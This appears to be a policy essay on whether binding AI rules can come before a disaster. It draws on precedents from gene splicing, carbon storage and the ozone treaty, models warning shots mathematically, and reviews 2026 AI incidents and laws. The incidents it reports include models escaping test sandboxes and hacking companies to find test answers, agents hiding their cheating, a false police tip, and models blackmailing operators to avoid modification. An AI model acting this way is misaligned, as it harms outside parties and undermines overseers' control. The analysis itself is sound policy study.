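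About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to resume their experiments. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now objected that nobody could measure the risks. Most of the others accepted precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) thinks they did so because they feared the federal government would impose harsher rules. Commercial interests were still small, though Berg had learned a few weeks earlier that two universities had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb writes that the whole effort would have looked self-serving if the others had known.

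### Rules attached to grants

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that set two kinds of precaution for each experiment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, where workers passed through airlocks and showered on the way out. Biological containment, from EK1 to EK3, meant using bacteria that would struggle to live outside the laboratory. EK1 was K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required researchers to weaken the strain until only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can contain a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 might still survive a spill. EK3 required tests on animals to confirm that the weakened strain was safe.

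One kind of containment could partly replace the other. A researcher cloning random pieces of monkey DNA, for example, could choose P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

The NIH could set conditions for its grants, but it had no authority over a laboratory that did not want a grant. Fredrickson, its director at the time, stresses in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that these were guidelines, not regulations. Johnson (1982) writes in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies applied them to the research they funded and that most companies chose to comply. The guidelines were therefore binding on federally funded universities but voluntary for drug companies.

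In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new statute could cover everyone. Members of that Congress introduced 12 bills, some of which would have required licences. Two bills got through committee, but neither house voted on any of them. Scientists had begun to lobby hard against legislation. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that 137 people signed a letter opposing the main Senate bill at the 1977 Gordon Conference, four years after the meeting that had raised the alarm.

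The failure of these bills fits the view that binding rules need a disaster. The public was alarmed and experts had drafts ready, but an organised group opposed the bills and nobody could point to a victim. Still, it would be unfair to blame lobbying alone. New evidence in 1977 suggested that the danger was smaller than the 1974 letter had implied, so Congress may have been right to stop.

One American city, Cambridge, Massachusetts, did legislate after its mayor warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory" at Harvard. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the city council set up a citizens' board to study gene-splicing research, then allowed the research in February 1977 under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The National Library of Medicine states that no state or local controls became law, but Johnson, who worked for Congress's research service, writes that several states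 and local governments adopted them.

### Britain's binding rule

Britain set up its first expert group on gene splicing within days of Berg's letter. In 1976 a second group recommended that laboratories be required to tell HSE about their experiments. Until that became law, laboratories were supposed to notify a new advisory group voluntarily, and some companies were reluctant. Hansard's *Genetic engineering and manipulation* (1978) lists six firms, including Glaxo and ICI, that the advisory group had discussed the problem with.

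Notification became compulsory on 1 August 1978. A minister explained in Hansard (1978) that the regulations went no further because the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 already protected workers and the public. HSE's inspectors could use the advisory group's guidance to judge whether a laboratory was meeting its general duties, and they could stop dangerous work. Because inspectors had these powers, the British system just about qualifies as a major-hazard regime, and it was anticipatory.

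Taylor's *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms* contrasts this with the usual history of workplace safety, in which progress came only after disasters. Taylor worked for HSE, whose own record sharpens the contrast. Compulsory notification for chemical sites came more than eight years after Flixborough, but for gene splicing, which had killed nobody, it came only four years after Berg's letter.

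Several things made gene splicing easier to regulate. The 1974 Act let ministers make regulations without a new statute. There were few laboratories, most of them depended on public money, and the scientists had asked for controls. No one had to rebuild an existing plant. An accident in a neighbouring field may also have helped. In 1973 smallpox escaped from a London laboratory and two people died, so British officials already knew that a germ could get out of a laboratory. A third person died in Birmingham in September 1978, six weeks after the new regulations took effect, apparently after another laboratory escape. Neither case involved gene splicing.

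The European Community followed with two directives in 1990. One covered work in laboratories and factories, and the other the release of modified organisms, such as crops, into the environment. Anyone planning a trial release needed approval in advance. Regulators again had little experience to go on, and Taylor thought the debate on releases was in many respects back where it had been in 1976.

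### Loosening the rules

The NIH lifted the American guidelines for most experiments, though more slowly than it should have. People who would wait for evidence fear that early rules never go away, and this case counts against that. Fredrickson admits that the guidelines needed revision within six months, but the NIH had included no procedure for changing them, so they were "practically frozen" for two and a half years. The revised version of January 1979 exempted many experiments and explained how to make further changes. In 1981 the NIH exempted most work with K-12, which about 80 percent of studies used. Some scientists then proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

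Experimental evidence was part of the reason for relaxing the rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes a test by the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists. Its researchers joined DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, to DNA that bacteria copy, and measured how well the combinations infected mouse cells. None was as infective as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less so.

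International competition also played a part. By late 1977 a French committee had approved an experiment at P3 that American researchers could do only at P4. EMBO's representative pressed for looser rules at an NIH hearing that December, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing work still barred in America. In January a joint workshop recommended lower containment for most experiments with viruses, and the NIH largely agreed. The science supported that decision, but AI regulators would face the same pressure from foreign competitors even if their tests were less reassuring.

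Europe tightened its rules on releasing modified organisms, while the American laboratory rules were relaxed. Governments approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and in 2001 the EU replaced the 1990 directive with a stricter one. Public distrust of food companies contributed a lot to this, as did an unrelated scandal over diseased British beef. The scientists who worked under the American rules wanted them relaxed and sat on the committee that could do it, whereas companies selling modified crops had no comparable position in Europe.

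### Was the caution necessary?

Fredrickson defended the original decision even though others later exploited the fear, arguing that uncertainty about a risk is a good reason for caution. Berg came to think the technology's success may have owed much to the early care, which reassured the public. Another reading is that scientists needlessly frightened themselves and everyone else, then spent years escaping rules they had invited.

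Views of Asilomar still differed at its fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in their editorial *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call it a "remarkable success story" but also say the fears seem to have been greatly overstated. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, in an essay in *Science* excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, argued that letting scientists govern themselves had created distrust in the long run. Imperiale also told NPR, in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2025), that control had been possible because the field was tiny, which it no longer is.

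Both readings are partly right. The laboratory precautions probably prevented very little harm, since the common experiments turned out to be safe. But nobody had evidence of that in 1974, and a pause of several months was a small sacrifice for getting some. The later delays are harder to defend. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted more experts on infectious disease, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Some of the excess caution therefore came from consulting too few of these experts rather than from regulating too early.

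Cobb concludes that the time to debate a technology is before it is commercialized. He thinks AI has passed that point and that little can be done until its harms become overwhelming. That is too gloomy as a general rule, since governments have regulated many profitable industries, though mostly after accidents. The NIH's method would also reach few of the companies building frontier AI, because private investors pay for most of their work.

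### Storing carbon dioxide

The European Union adopted a directive on storing carbon dioxide underground in April 2009, before any storage accident in Europe. Companies capture the gas from factories or power stations and pump it deep into old gas fields or porous rock, where it is meant to stay permanently. An operator needs a permit to inject the gas. It must study the rock, show that there is no significant risk of a leak, and submit plans for monitoring the gas and dealing with any leak. Inspectors visit at least once a year while the site is operating. Regulators can order repairs or withdraw the permit, and the operator normally remains responsible for the site for at least 20 years after it closes.

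Carbon dioxide is heavier than air and can suffocate people. In 1986 a natural cloud of it from Lake Nyos in Cameroon killed about 1,700. But a well-chosen storage site is much more likely to leak slowly than to release such a cloud, and Norway had stored about a million tonnes a year beneath the North Sea since 1996 without a serious leak. European legislators cared at least as much about keeping the gas out of the atmosphere as about preventing sudden deaths. The directive is therefore clearly anticipatory, but it deals with a milder hazard than a reactor or a chlorine store.

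The companies covered by the directive were also unusually willing to be regulated. Existing laws on waste and water made it doubtful whether they could store carbon dioxide at all, and the directive removed those obstacles. Investors wanted to know who would be liable for a leak in 50 years' time. Like the American reactor law of 1954, the directive opened a business to companies instead of restricting one they already had. Few have used it so far, so Europe has had little chance to find out whether its early rules work. The first project to get a permit, off the Dutch coast, never stored any gas, and its backers cancelled it in 2017.

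### Borrowing another country's disaster

Singapore's safety-case rules took effect on 1 September 2017, although the country had not had a chemical disaster on the scale of Flixborough. According to *Safety Case Implementation in Singapore* (Go, 2019), the regulator acted because plants were growing in number and complexity, and because some incidents there could have turned into major accidents. Go does not name the incidents, but a fire at Shell's refinery on the island of Bukom had burned for more than a day in 2011 without killing anyone.

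In May 2013 officials, company representatives and a trade union toured Europe to see how other governments managed such sites. The government announced its plan in March 2015 and asked for comments the following January. According to the Ministry of Manpower's *Public Consultation on the Proposed WSH Major Hazard Installations Regulations* (2016), companies were "generally supportive" and worried mainly about deadlines and confidential information. A new plant cannot start until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Operators must resubmit the case every five years, and must report fires, explosions and leaks even if nobody is hurt.

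This was easier for Singapore than for most countries. Many of its plants belong to multinational companies that had already written safety cases in Europe, and one party has governed since 1959, so ministers could expect to pass the rules they chose. Even so, the rules took more than four years from the study tour. The regulator then found familiar weaknesses in the safety cases. Some operators overestimated how well their safety equipment would prevent accidents, and others relied on measures designed at headquarters without fully understanding them.

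*Safe Case*, a page from TÜV Rheinland, which sells safety services, lists Denmark, the Netherlands, Australia and Brunei as other countries with regimes like Britain's. Denmark and the Netherlands had to follow the Seveso directive. Australia's offshore rules are a better example of free choice, since the federal government adopted safety cases in the 1990s in response to Piper Alpha rather than a disaster in its own waters. But a country that copies rules made after another country's accident may discover their gaps only after an accident of its own. In 2009 a well at Montara, off Australia's north-west coast, blew out and leaked oil for ten weeks. Everyone on the rig got off safely, but an inquiry found that the offshore safety regulator had not been responsible for the integrity of wells, and the government then gave it that job.

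Governments cannot yet borrow AI rules in this way, because no country has had an AI disaster that others might learn from. A refinery in Singapore holds the same dangerous substances as one in Rotterdam, so an official in Singapore can argue that what happened in Europe could happen at home. AI developers can take the safety case from the chemical industry, but an explosion at a gas plant gives a legislator little reason to believe that a language model is dangerous. Disasters sometimes influence the law in other fields, as Aberfan did in Britain. But governments can be slow to learn even from an accident in the same industry, as the United States was between Piper Alpha and Macondo.

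Borrowing rules could matter more after a first serious AI accident if it harmed only one country. The others could then act in response to that country's loss, and those with trained staff and draft rules would probably act first. An accident that spread through the internet might leave no country unharmed.

### What a search for early action finds

AI researchers have also looked for precedents outside major-hazard law. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Katja Grace's study of whether the familiar story of Asilomar was true, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) then examined 20 leads on attempts to deal with a severe problem a decade or more ahead. Its benchmark was the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. Nine years before anyone built a bomb,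 Szilard persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*.

The survey scored each case out of ten, using a weighted average of seven criteria. How many years ahead people acted (weighted 20 out of 44) and how little feedback they had while working on a solution (10) made up about two thirds of the score. The other criteria were the novelty and severity of the threat, how far other scientists shared the concern, how complex a prediction the solution needed and how specific it was. Szilard scored 7.24 and Asilomar about 5.7. None of the 20 cases was clearly as prescient as Szilard, though early warnings about antibiotic resistance came close at 7.11. Six cases seemed worth more study.

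These scores are rough. One researcher assigned all of them after about 30 minutes on each case, and for more than half the cases the highest plausible score was above Szilard's. The survey's criteria were also stricter than a legislature has to meet, because a law can take effect before a disaster without anyone having foreseen the danger decades earlier. Efforts that could learn as they went along scored low, but being able to learn that way is an advantage for a regulator.

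Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* examines six attempts by scientists or companies to restrain themselves. In the successful ones, some event had made the risk seem plausible. The event was the approach of war with Germany for Szilard's later campaign to keep nuclear research secret, and partly the worrying results from Berg's and others' laboratories for Asilomar. Scientists working on nanotechnology had no such event, and their attempt failed. Loke warns that six cases, several of them from biology, cannot establish a general rule. Still, the event before Asilomar was an experiment that hurt nobody, so requiring such an event is much weaker than requiring a disaster.

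Any history that starts from famous disasters will make early regulation look rarer than it is. Suppose governments regulate 10 of 20 dangerous industries early, and that this cuts the chance of a defining disaster from 80 percent to 20 percent. The early group would have about two disasters and the other group about eight. A historian who studies those ten disasters will find that the rules came afterwards in eight cases, and may conclude that governments almost always wait, even though they acted first in half the industries. The historian misses most of the early regulation because most of the industries regulated early had no disaster to study.

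An early regime that worked can look the same as one that nobody needed, because no disaster follows in either case. Only separate evidence can distinguish them, such as EMBO's experiment or the containment building that held at Three Mile Island. Searching for early regimes makes early action look more common than it is, because it misses the hazards that governments ignored until people died. Reactor licensing, Britain's gene-splicing rules and the carbon storage directive show that governments can act first. Estimating how often they do would require listing dangerous industries without regard to their accidents, then dating the first binding rules and the first disaster in each.

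## Whether AI will give a survivable warning, and whether warnings produce rules

Governments that act only after an accident could still regulate AI in time if the first serious accident is small enough to survive and leads to binding rules. Nobody knows how likely a small accident is to come first, but simple arithmetic shows what that likelihood depends on. Some evidence already exists on whether warnings lead to rules, because in 2026 companies and governments disclosed at least ten cases of AI models breaking into outside computer systems that nobody had meant them to attack.

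### How many warnings to expect

The sizes of earthquakes and wars roughly follow a power law, in which events become rarer by a fixed factor each time the size doubles. If AI harms follow one too, the chance that an event above a warning level s also exceeds a catastrophic level S is:

p = (s/S)^α

The index α determines how quickly large events become rare. When it is low, a fairly large share of events are enormous.

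Suppose an AI accident counts as a warning if it kills at least 10 people and as a catastrophe if it kills at least 100,000, so the catastrophe threshold S is 10,000 times the warning threshold s. These figures and all the other inputs here are illustrative. If α is 0.5, then p is the square root of 1/10,000, or 1 percent, and an average of 1/p − 1 = 99 warnings come before the first catastrophe. But there is still about a one in ten chance that the catastrophe is among the first ten events.

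Making rules also takes time. If λ events a year reach the warning level and a regime takes L years to build, the expected number of catastrophes in that period is λpL. The chance of at least one, assuming the events are independent, is:

1 − exp(−λpL)

If two events occur each year and each has a 1 percent chance of being a catastrophe, there is an 18 percent chance that a catastrophe comes before a regime that takes ten years to build, roughly the time Britain needed after Flixborough. The chance falls to 4 percent if the regime takes two years.

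| α | Chance that one event is a catastrophe | Average number of warnings first | Catastrophe before a ten-year regime | Catastrophe before a two-year regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 99 | 18% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 9 | 86% | 33% |

Governments can shorten the delay but cannot choose α, which matters more. If α is 1, they can take their time. If it is 0.25, even a government that finishes in two years runs a one-in-three risk, so only rules made before the first warning offer much protection. In the middle case, having a draft ready could remove more than three quarters of the risk.

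Assuming a constant number of events a year is probably too optimistic, because AI is spreading so quickly. If the two events a year doubled annually, a government that took five years to act would face about 89 events instead of 10. With p at 1 percent, the chance of a catastrophe before it acted would rise from about 10 percent to 59 percent.

Under a power law, the number of recorded warnings depends on how severe an incident must be to count as one, so a long list of minor incidents is not in itself a sign of greater danger. If α is 0.5, making that threshold 100 times lower gives ten times as many warnings, each a tenth as likely to be a catastrophe. The product λp, and therefore the risk, stays the same.

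### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula assumes that small and large accidents have the same kinds of causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that assumption in *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, August 2025), which accompanies their book on superintelligence. They argue that the harm an AI does is not proportional to its capability. It might do no harm until it was capable enough to defeat humanity, and then nobody could stop it. If they are right, counting small AI accidents does not help estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

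This objection is strong for a takeover by a superintelligence and much weaker for other AI disasters. Cyberattacks and engineered diseases can be almost any size. Some losses of control have also been partial. The OpenAI models that attacked another company in July 2026 were trying to find the answers to a test, and there is no sign of a larger goal. So at least some failures of control appear early, though the most dangerous kind might not.

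An AI that hid its failures would also make the formula useless, because people would see few warnings or none. Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems in four incidents, and Anthropic says they never tried to conceal the evidence. That is reassuring about those four cases, but a search like Anthropic's is least likely to find cases in which concealment worked. The agents Bengio described to the Security Council had hidden their cheating.

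Companies can miss a warning even when the AI hides nothing. One of the four Claude incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had left out some of the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider later search, in which an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found nothing else as serious.

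The arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the fixes that engineers often make before a law takes effect. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Apollo 1, whose three astronauts died in a fire on the launch pad in 1967. NASA understood its spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes, and six of the seven later crews it sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies can learn this way, because the companies do not understand what happens inside their models and simply retrain them until the bad behaviour is rare.

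The investigations of 2026 were better than that description suggests. Anthropic's researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, then checked what the model did next. The model still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm. This is useful evidence against the theory that it attacked only because it thought the target was simulated. The test identifies circumstances in which the model misbehaves, but an engineer would also want to know the mechanism.

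### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

The most harmful AI incidents of 2025 involved people who killed themselves or lost touch with reality after long conversations with chatbots. California then passed a law on companion chatbots. In laboratory tests that year, models tried to blackmail their operators to avoid being modified, but only in contrived scenarios. In November, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few. The next month, a House committee took evidence from the company.

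The first incident to get sustained attention from governments came in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, discovered an intruder in its systems and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder was an AI agent, which had reached some internal data and credentials over a weekend. The company found no tampering with the models it offers to the public and told the police, but it did not know whose AI was responsible.

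Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual restrictions switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. They also used four accounts on other services. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented.

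Other companies then checked their own records. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the announcements that followed through the end of September, including one from Meta that a model had hacked another company during a test. The public learned of many of the incidents months after they happened.

| What the AI did | When | Known harm | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
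| A Claude model broke into an outside system during a test | January 2026 | Unauthorised access | Anthropic, 9 September |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test | May | Unauthorised access | Google, 18 September, after a newspaper asked |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics site | 18 June | No access to personal information | Australia's prime minister, 24 September |
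| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | July | Access to internal data and credentials | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | July | Police received false information | Police and Anthropic, 9 October |
| A Claude model filed 20 visa applications on a real government site | May and August | None; officials processed no applications | State Department and Anthropic, 9 October |

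On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published its findings on another case. It was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

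Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases including the visa applications and the police tip. The company described their real-world impact as minimal and considered them much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) explains that the model in the visa case was supposed to fill in a practice form. When that form failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted it.

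Two other events in late 2026 alarmed people about AI, though there was much less evidence that an AI had misbehaved. In October the developers of PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, issued emergency fixes for two serious flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI models. Several organisations restricted access to their sites while they installed the fixes, but nobody had reported mass attacks by late that month. In November a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and American air traffic. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. The clearest link to AI was indirect, since organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and hurried patches can break things. Without better evidence, neither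 event should count as an AI accident.

### What officials did

Members of Congress responded to the Hugging Face incident within days. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to take emergency action against a dangerous model, according to a news report republished by Lieu's office (2026). A second bill, from six House members of both parties, would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to another report from Lieu's office.

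The Kill Switch bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the published draft generally excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that state officials said the OpenAI incident was not serious enough to require a report.

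OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which found the information insufficient and opened an investigation. Whether the company had to report the incident is disputed. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it did, but that future incidents may fall outside the law. Fischer and Presta (2026) think in *AI Goes Off Script* that the answer is unclear even for this incident. Still, the EU could begin investigating within three months because it had passed its law before the incident.

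The White House reacted most strongly to the mildest incidents. On 9 October, after hearing about the visa applications, the leaders of its new AI task force said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or punish a company that stayed silent. The task force first met formally six days later. It commissioned a report on AI risks and assigned one of its leaders to design a reporting system, but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

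Officials seem to have cared more about whose systems an incident involved than about how severe it was. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was far more sophisticated than the bogus visa applications, but the applications used a State Department form. This fits Krueger's argument that politicians take AI more seriously once they see that it threatens them too, although the few bogus applications posed little threat to anyone's life.

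### Do warning shots change much?

In 2022 Soares doubted that warning shots would change much, mainly because of how governments responded to the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but Soares thought the possibility alone should have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, which few people do and which has brought little benefit. Because governments did not take even that easy step after millions of deaths, he saw little reason to expect them to regulate AI, which is far more profitable and harder to control.

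That June, the pseudonymous writer lc (2022) had already defended the opposite view in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*. lc argued that the public treats a nuclear meltdown as something that should never happen and blames officials when it does, but does not expect governments to prevent pandemics. lc expected that if an AI killed large numbers of people, everyone would know which company had built it and Congress would create a regulator like the FDA. One reader agreed that a large disaster would have this effect but feared that a small one would not, and thought small ones were more likely because weaker AI would cause them.

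The events of 2026 support parts of both arguments. It took five days to establish whose models had attacked Hugging Face, so the public knew whom to blame. But nobody died, and no American law passed. When Fischer and Presta reviewed the law at the end of November, no federal statute clearly required companies to report such incidents. It is too early to blame Congress for this, because the incident was then less than five months old. The Oil Pollution Act took 17 months, and even the American offshore rule after Macondo took six months.

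Yudkowsky and Soares predicted in 2025 that warnings would be unclear, and their prediction has held up well. OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security problem. It later explained in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that its models had resorted to unintended strategies to solve hard tasks. Industry critics blamed careless security. Bolt (2026) reported in *Even After an AI Cyberattack* that Hugging Face's own chief executive thought existing cybersecurity laws were probably sufficient.

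They also expected companies to use a disaster as an argument for building better AI. OpenAI's announcement did urge defenders to try its models. That advice served OpenAI's interests, but it also had some merit, because Hugging Face had used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because they could not tell a victim studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model and advised other companies to have one ready. People who want tighter limits on AI and people who want fewer can therefore both cite the incident.

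Yudkowsky and Soares were less accurate about the scale of the reaction. They described the response to earlier warning signs as "a collective shrug" and expected each new escape attempt to attract less notice. Official attention grew between July and October 2026, and Dempsey described a "policy and regulatory whirlwind" in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models in September, though no law required it to.

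Attention may still fade if incidents continue without serious harm. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) found that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters beforehand but did not act on them. For example, some engineers knew that cold could damage the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*, but the organisation had grown used to the problem. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of existential risk from AI, which Soares fears, but their evidence gives some support to his pessimism about warnings.

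### The ozone hole

A warning can lead to binding rules even if it hurts no one. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists 12 events or kinds of event that activists used to argue for controls on a technology. The best example of a discovery leading to a treaty is the hole in the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light.

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. They later strengthened it into a ban.

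AI Impacts also credits the discovery with the Vienna Convention of 1985, but governments adopted that agreement in March, two months before the British paper appeared, and the agreement contained no limits on CFCs. This sequence suggests that scientific theory was enough to start negotiations and the measurement helped make later limits possible. Negotiators agreed on those limits without waiting for proof that CFCs had caused the hole, which came shortly afterwards.

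AI Impacts rates the harm from the ozone hole as significant, citing an estimate of how many extra skin cancers a 10 percent loss of ozone would cause. That was a forecast, and when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, no particular death could be attributed to the hole. The protocol is therefore an exception to the claim that binding rules need a disaster, but it was an easier case than AI. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support limits because it expected to sell substitutes. The harm would also build up slowly, so governments had time to tighten the treaty as they learned more.

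AI has no theory as reliable as Molina and Rowland's chemistry, but researchers could measure how models behave. Other laboratories can check a finding that a model exceeded its instructions in nine of 43 runs. If several of them found the rate rising with each new generation of models, legislators would have evidence closer to the ozone record than to a single strange story.

In the other events on the list, the response depended little on the number of deaths. Three Mile Island did no measurable harm but led to stricter regulation, while the COVID pandemic left the rules on virus research largely unchanged. In 1972 a journalist revealed that American government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study them, and within two years Congress passed a law on research with human subjects. Because the list is built from famous events, it cannot show how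 often warnings succeed.

### What would settle it

Better records could provide a rough estimate of α. For example, regulators might count 100 AI incidents over several years that each cost at least $1 million, ten of which cost at least $100 million. The number of incidents falls by a factor of 10 as the cost threshold rises by a factor of 100, so α would be log 10 ÷ log 100, or 0.5. Investigators would also have to check whether the more expensive incidents had the same causes as the less expensive ones. If they did not, the formula would not be a sound basis for predicting even larger incidents.

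Companies' voluntary announcements are not a good enough source of warnings. The public learned of the 2026 incidents from companies, victims, outside researchers and government testers, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. In October three US agencies published voluntary guidance that defines near misses as well as incidents and asks companies to keep detailed records. Hoefer warns that a candid report could help someone sue the company that wrote it, so companies may leave out what regulators most need to know. Some legal protection for prompt, honest reports would probably improve the data.

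The dispute over whether warnings produce rules will be easier to judge in about a year. The two House bills expire with the current Congress in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February. If Congress has made incident reporting or safety audits compulsory by December 2027, and no AI accident has killed many people by then, Soares will have been too pessimistic about warnings. Congress will by then have had as much time as it took to pass the Oil Pollution Act, so his doubts will be much harder to dismiss if it has still done nothing. A law that exempted testing would be a poor response to the incidents of 2026, because most of the break-ins happened during tests.

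## What has been built for AI by December 2026

Of the AI laws now in force, the European Union's duties for general-purpose models come closest to a major-hazard regime, and legislators passed them before any defining AI disaster. California also has a binding law, but it mainly makes developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US government relies on voluntary promises and on powers that Congress created for other purposes. Three serious bills are circulating in Congress, but none has passed.

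The table compares the three laws with one of those bills, the FRONTIER Act, in the version its sponsors introduced in July 2026.

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and notification | 10²⁵ training operations; developer notifies the European Commission | 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue; no registration | Same thresholds; developer files a statement with a state office | 10²⁶ operations; developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years register annually |
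| Demonstration of safety | Tests and risk assessments, which the regulator can demand | Published safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as California | The same, plus yearly audits; licensed verifiers assess the largest developers |
| Power to stop | Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | None | Commerce secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
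| Emergency planning | Company's own response only | Company's own response only | Company's own response only | Company's own response only |
| Incident reporting | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million a day; $10 million a day and prison for defying a stop order |

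The widest gap is in emergency planning. Chemical companies and local authorities must prepare for an accident that affects people nearby, but none of these texts requires anyone to prepare the public for an AI accident.

### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use, such as screening job applicants. It had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators were still working on the text when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added such duties. A year after the release, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups, but failed. The duties probably survived partly because most of the companies facing the heaviest ones were American.

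A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must then test the model, reduce any risks that could affect the whole Union, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test the model itself. A company with €20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

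Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that the European Commission accepts as a way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to write a safety framework and a report on each model's risks, which together come close to a safety case. But they can put a model on sale before the AI Office has accepted the report. Here the EU's rules resemble Britain's chemical rules of 1984 more than its stricter offshore rules of 1992.

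The Act also took effect in stages. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. As with the imaginary chlorine store that exploded in 1987, the accident happened when only part of the regime was in force. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is a serious gap because many of the 2026 break-ins happened during tests.

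### What California and New York left out

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stronger bill than the state's current law, SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and contains neither requirement.

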